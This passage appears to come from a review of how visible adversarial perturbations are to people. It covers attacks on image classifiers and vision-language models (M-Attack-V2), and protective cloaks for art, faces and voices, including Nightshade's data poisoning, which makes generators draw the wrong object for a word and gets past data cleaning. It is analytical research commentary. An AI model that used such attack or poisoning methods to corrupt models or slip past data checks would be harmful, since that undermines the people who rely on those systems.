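The result for cAdv differs sharply from the original study, where people chose between altered and genuine images almost evenly. The questions differed, and the original study gave people only three seconds. For SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues also used a classifier that was harder to fool because it had been through adversarial training. In the original study, cAdv fooled ordinary networks more than 99 per cent of the time. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the resistant network forced the attacks to make more obvious changes, and that earlier researchers may have picked their best images as examples. SCOOTER therefore shows that these attacks are visible when they target a resistant network, but they might be harder to spot when they target an ordinary one.

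The participants had a median age of 29, and South African was the most common nationality. The researchers couldn't control what screens participants used. These limits could shift the averages somewhat but are unlikely to explain differences of one to nearly three points on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't ask participants what the images showed, so the study doesn't establish whether the images kept their labels. This matters most for ACA, which produces new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals.

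### GPT-4o and automatic scores as judges

A SCOOTER experiment costs about £215 ($293), mostly in payments to participants. Fazlija and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o could rate a full set of altered images for about $5, so they tested it with nearly the same instructions, showing it one image at a time. It rated 95.8 per cent of genuine photographs as real and identified about 90 per cent of the altered images from four of the six attacks. It did much worse on the other two, AdvPP and ACA, which people also found harder. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, whereas people's average was −0.52.

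Researchers can therefore use GPT-4o to reject attacks with obvious flaws before paying for a test with human participants, but people may still notice attacks that it doesn't reject. The study tested only this model, which dates from 2024, so newer models may give different results.

The researchers also compared people's ratings with seven automatic scores for sets of images. A combined ranking put NCF first, although people found it the least convincing, and put AdvPP and ACA last. On one of the scores, a Fréchet distance like FID but with features from a different network, NCF did best, at 147, and AdvPP did worst, at 1,865.

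Fazlija and colleagues take this as evidence that such scores don't match human perception, but the sizes of the image sets may explain part of the result. A Fréchet distance tends to come out too high when calculated from few images, and AdvPP had less than a tenth as many as NCF. SemanticAdv had the second-smallest set, about 420 images, and the second-worst distance. A fairer comparison would use the same photographs and the same number of images for every attack. Fazlija and colleagues have published the images and ratings, so other researchers could run this comparison.

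### Equal budgets and unequal visibility

Norm-limited attacks can be visible too. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice the changes made by M-Attack-V2, their attack on models that answer questions about images. Viewers saw 25 altered and 25 unaltered images in random order and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The table shows the averages over ten groups of viewers at two L∞ budgets.

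| Budget | Altered images identified | Unaltered images identified |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% |
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58 per cent of the altered images passed as clean at the larger budget, even though viewers were looking for perturbations. But viewers called only 2 per cent of the clean images perturbed, so they were far from guessing. At the smaller budget, 8/255, they called 27.4 per cent of the altered images and 6.9 per cent of the clean ones perturbed. The perturbations are harder to see at the smaller budget, but viewers suspected altered images more often than clean ones at both.

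The viewers were also cautious about calling an image altered, and cautious people miss changes that they could pick out if they had to choose. Signal detection theory is a standard way to separate caution from sensitivity. Its simplest model predicts that viewers shown one altered and one clean image would correctly pick the altered one about 90 per cent of the time at 16/255 and 73 per cent at 8/255. These estimates are rough because they treat all viewers and images as alike, and the true figures could be quite different.

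In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. Because participants had to select half the images, the average selection rate was fixed at 50 per cent, and the results show only how the attacks compare with one another. Participants selected 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2 and 30 per cent from its predecessor, M-Attack.

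## Protective perturbations for artworks, faces and voices

People sometimes add adversarial perturbations to their own files. An illustrator may want to post paintings without an image generator learning to copy their style. People who publish photographs or recordings of themselves may want to stop others from recognising their faces or cloning their voices. They add the perturbation before publishing, so that the file misleads a model but still looks or sounds good enough to use.

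An attacker usually needs to fool people who have never seen the original, whereas an artist knows the original well and will show clients the altered version. The change can be visible as long as the artist is willing to publish the result. Owners can't revise a file after someone has downloaded it, so the perturbation also has to work against models and countermeasures that don't exist yet.

### Fawkes and photographs of faces

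*Fawkes* (2020) describes a program that protects people against companies that collect photographs from the web to train face-recognition models. The program adds a perturbation, called a cloak, to a person's photographs so that a network's features for them resemble those of someone else. A model trained on the cloaked photographs learns the wrong features for that person, so it should misidentify them in an unaltered picture, such as a frame from a security camera.

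Fawkes limits the cloak with DSSIM, a dissimilarity score usually defined as (1 − SSIM)/2. By that definition, its budget of 0.007 corresponds to an SSIM of 0.986. When the user and the company had the same feature network, the protection worked every time at budgets above 0.005. The researchers judged a cloak at 0.007 "barely detectable by the naked eye" and noted that earlier work had called DSSIM values of up to 0.2 imperceptible. A DSSIM of 0.2 corresponds to an SSIM of 0.6, which is lower than the 0.69 of the heavily compressed boat picture that Wang and colleagues used as an example of poor quality.

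*Oriole* (2021) tested the same budget on 54 photographs of at least 3 million pixels each, which is closer to the size people upload today. The researchers could easily see the cloaks, although they had found them imperceptible on small images. They relied on their own judgment of visibility, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a budget chosen on small images.

### How Glaze computes a cloak

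*Glaze* (2023) protects artists against image generators trained on their work to imitate their style. The researchers first tried adapting Fawkes, but artists rated its protection successful only 41 per cent of the time. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, whereas an image generator's features describe objects, layout and colour as well as style. Fawkes steers an image's features towards those of an unrelated picture, so it uses much of its perturbation budget on features unrelated to style.

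Glaze instead uses a generator to redraw the artwork in a different style, and makes the features of the original resemble those of the redrawn version. Both show the same scene, so most of the difference between them is in style. The program minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\,x+\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here x is the artwork, δ the cloak, T the other style and Ω(x,T) the redrawn version. Φ extracts the features, p is the budget of 0.05, and α weights the penalty. The artist publishes x + δ and never needs to show anyone the redrawn version.

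The second term is a hinge, as in Qin and colleagues' audio attack, so a cloak with an LPIPS distance of 0.04 adds no penalty. A cloak at 0.08 exceeds the 0.05 budget by 0.03, which adds 0.3 to the total if α is 10. The total can still fall if the extra distortion reduces the first term by more than 0.3, so the budget is strict only when α is large. Fawkes uses the same kind of penalty with DSSIM.

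### What artists accepted

In the Glaze study, 1,156 artists each saw three pairs of original and cloaked artworks and said whether they would post the cloaked version on their own website. Artists also compared imitations with a victim's real work and rated how well Glaze had prevented the copying. The table combines both sets of results.

| LPIPS budget | Rated the protection successful | Willing to post the cloaked work |
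|---|---|---|
| No cloak | 4.6% | – |
| 0.03 | – | 94.3% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | Over 92% |
| 0.1 | 95.9% | – |
| 0.2 | 96.1% | About 33% |

Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 improved protection by less than 3 points and deterred most of the artists, so 0.05 is the better choice of the two. There are no protection rates for budgets between zero and 0.05, though, so it is unclear whether a fainter cloak would work nearly as well.

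The survey measured whether artists would post cloaked work, not whether they could see the change. A third of the artists would have used cloaks at 0.2, even though these are plainly visible. Some said that losing their style to a machine would be worse than losing some image quality, and more than 80 per cent already posted their work with watermarks or at reduced resolution. Buyers and other viewers, who have less to gain from the protection, might be less tolerant.

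### Nightshade

*Nightshade* (2023) aims to make an image generator produce the wrong thing for a particular word. For example, it alters a photograph of a dog so that its features resemble those of a cat, but keeps the dog caption. A generator trained on enough of these pairs starts to draw cats when asked for dogs. With 200 altered pictures, the attack succeeded more than 84 per cent of the time.

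Real photographs with the wrong captions, such as a cat labelled as a dog, have a similar effect, but an attacker needs several times as many of them, and anyone checking the training data would spot the mismatch. Nightshade's changes therefore have to get past the people and programs that clean the data. Nightshade's objective has the same form as Glaze's, with an LPIPS budget of 0.07. The claim that the altered photographs look identical to the originals rests on printed examples, because the study's 185 participants rated the damaged generators' output and didn't look for changes in the photographs.

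### Combining SSIM with a low-frequency penalty

Other defences try to spoil the output of programs that edit faces, for instance by changing a person's hair colour or age. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense*, introduced one called GRASP. With M as the editing program and x′ as the protected photograph, their loss is

$$-\lVert M(x)-M(x')\rVert_2^2 + \big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')\big) + \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_1$$

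The first term rewards changes in the edited result. The last is the low-frequency penalty from SSAH, where φ keeps only the coarse content of the image. (The paper prints SSIM where it must mean 1 − SSIM, since minimising SSIM would make the images less alike.)

The terms conflict, because a change that disrupts the editing program usually makes the photograph look less like the original. GRASP computes a separate gradient for each term. When two of them, a and b, point in partly opposite directions, it removes from each the part that works against the other:

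$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}\,b$$

If a is (1, 0) and b is (−1, 1), the new a is (0.5, 0.5), which is at right angles to b. A small step along it therefore advances the first goal without setting back the second. The table shows what each part contributes against StarGAN, one of the editing programs. A forgery counts as disrupted if it differs from the normal output by more than a fixed distance.

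| Loss | Forgeries disrupted | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption only | 100% | 0.938 | 0.031 |
| With SSIM | 100% | 0.963 | 0.018 |
| With SSIM and low-frequency penalty | 24.8% | 0.994 | 0.002 |
| The same, with gradient projection | 100% | 0.986 | 0.008 |

Projection restored the protection and kept most of the improvement in image quality. But it may not have been necessary. The version without projection weighted all three terms equally, while the full method used tuned weights. A smaller weight on the low-frequency penalty might also have restored much of the protection.

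GRASP also fell short of the abstract's 100 per cent success rate against the editing program AttGAN, where it succeeded on 76.2 to 96.2 per cent of photographs, depending on the dataset. Blurring each pixel over a 5-by-5 square reduced GRASP's success rate against StarGAN to 26 per cent. With the same blurring, an older defence that puts more of its changes into low frequencies had a success rate of 57.4 per cent, though it distorted the photographs more. Yue Li and colleagues measured image quality only with formulas and LPIPS, and didn't test whether people notice the changes.

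### Voices and the masking threshold

A voice-conversion program can make one person's speech sound like another's using a short sample of the other person's voice. *Voice Guard* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2023) alters the sample so that the program encodes it as a different speaker's. Its loss moves the program's encoding of the voice towards another person's and away from the real speaker's. As in Qin and colleagues' attack, the loss also includes α times the average amount by which the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold.

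Voice Guard first takes 3,000 steps to find a strong perturbation, then adds the masking penalty and searches for the largest α at which the protection still works. It sets no fixed perceptual limit. The paper gives one constant in the threshold formula as 0.6025, where Qin and colleagues have 6.025. If this is more than a misprint, Voice Guard's thresholds for individual maskers are 5.4 dB too high and may allow audible noise.

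Adding the masking model raised the predicted quality of the protected recordings from 3.71 to 4.07 out of 5 in a test against a voice converter called AdaIN-VC. It also slightly weakened the protection, as a speaker-recognition program matched 13.6 per cent of the cloned recordings to the real speaker, up from 10.4 per cent. The quality figures are mean opinion scores, which are normally averages of listeners' ratings, but here a neural network predicted them.

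*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) replaces the penalty with a hard limit. After each of 80 steps, the program clips the recording's spectrogram so that components below the masking threshold can rise no higher than the threshold, and audible components can change by at most a small fixed amount. The user has no penalty weight to tune. Protecting one recording against the converter FreeVC took 2 seconds, compared with 57 for Voice Guard. Because the frames overlap, some components can still end up above the threshold, as in Schönherr and colleagues' attack.

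Xu also tested Voice Guard and AntiFake, which puts its quality terms directly into the loss. The table shows the results for FreeVC. Protection is the share of cloned recordings that a speaker-verification program rejected. AntiFake's quality weight is given relative to its value in the main comparison.

| Method | Clones rejected | Predicted quality (out of 5) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, quality weight × 0.5 | 95.0% | 1.57 | 1.22 |
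| AntiFake, quality weight × 1 | 77.6% | 3.22 | 1.95 |
| AntiFake, quality weight × 2 | 55.2% | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| AntiFake, quality weight × 5 | 3.3% | 3.80 | 2.99 |
| Voice Guard | 84.4% | 2.99 | 1.79 |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 98.8% | 3.80 | 2.86 |

AntiFake protected recordings well only when it damaged them badly, while Silence-the-Mimic combined strong protection with some of the best quality scores. Its advantage was smaller in other tests. With another converter, TriAAN-VC, the same verification program rejected 65.6 per cent of clones made from recordings protected by Silence-the-Mimic and 67.6 per cent of those protected by Voice Guard. On ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose model neither method had access to, the rejection rate was 71.5 per cent for Silence-the-Mimic and 81.8 per cent for AntiFake, though AntiFake's recordings scored much worse for quality.

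No listeners took part in this study either. A PESQ score of 2.86 is far below the maximum of about 4.5, so it does not support the claim that the perturbation is imperceptible. Voice Guard's predicted quality was more than a point lower here than in its own paper, but the two studies used different prediction networks and attacked different converters.

Other voice defences use cruder measures. *SafeSpeech* (2025), which aims to stop people from training a model on someone's recordings, combines a spectrogram distance with STOI, a score that estimates how intelligible speech is. Speech can be intelligible despite audible noise, so a good STOI score is weak evidence that people can't hear the perturbation. *CloneShield* (2025) computes one perturbation for a group of recordings and adjusts it for each recording on the mel scale to preserve sound quality.

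### Music

HarmonyCloak protects instrumental music by making it useless as training data. According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025), it adds noise that brings a model's training loss on the music close to zero. With almost no error left to reduce, the model learns almost nothing from the piece. AI Musicpreneur, a marketing blog, reports a blind test with about 50 people in which only one, an audiophile, heard any change, and only in two of 15 samples. This result would be better evidence than most voice defences have, but the blog doesn't describe the test in enough detail to judge it.

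MusicShield shifts a track's features towards those of another piece and uses psychoacoustic masking to hide the change. My Music My Choice does something similar for sung vocals. Binghamton University, where researchers are developing it, says a protected vocal will sound exactly the same to listeners. In earlier listening tests, few masked recordings sounded identical to the original when people could compare the two.

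### Later attacks and the developers' replies

Later studies weakened several of these protections. *Glaze* tested its own cloaks against a training method that others had designed to defeat Fawkes and similar face cloaks, and against added noise and JPEG compression. Artists still rated the protection successful more than 85 per cent of the time, in some cases because the countermeasures themselves made the imitations look worse. The paper argues that styles are easier to protect than faces because a face recogniser gives a single name, so weakening a cloak can be enough to restore the right answer, whereas any remaining trace of a cloak still alters what an image generator produces.

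The developers released Glaze in March 2023 and described two serious attempts to break it over the next three months. They reported that it withstood both, and supported this with example images. However, they don't expect it to last, and have told users that future attacks could expose artworks already online. An artist's older, uncloaked work also weakens the protection, although artists still rated it successful 87.2 per cent of the time when only a quarter of the training images were cloaked.

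HarmonyCloak's developers told New Atlas that their noise is different for every song, so an attacker would need to know the settings for each track. This would slow down anyone stripping the protection from a large collection, but wouldn't protect a single song that someone particularly wanted to copy. Xu tried four common kinds of audio processing on Silence-the-Mimic, and more than 91 per cent of the clones were still rejected. None of the four was designed to defeat Silence-the-Mimic, whereas Dompteur's developers set themselves the harder test of attacks designed to defeat their own system. Glaze's developers see their tool as giving artists some protection until laws and regulations catch up.
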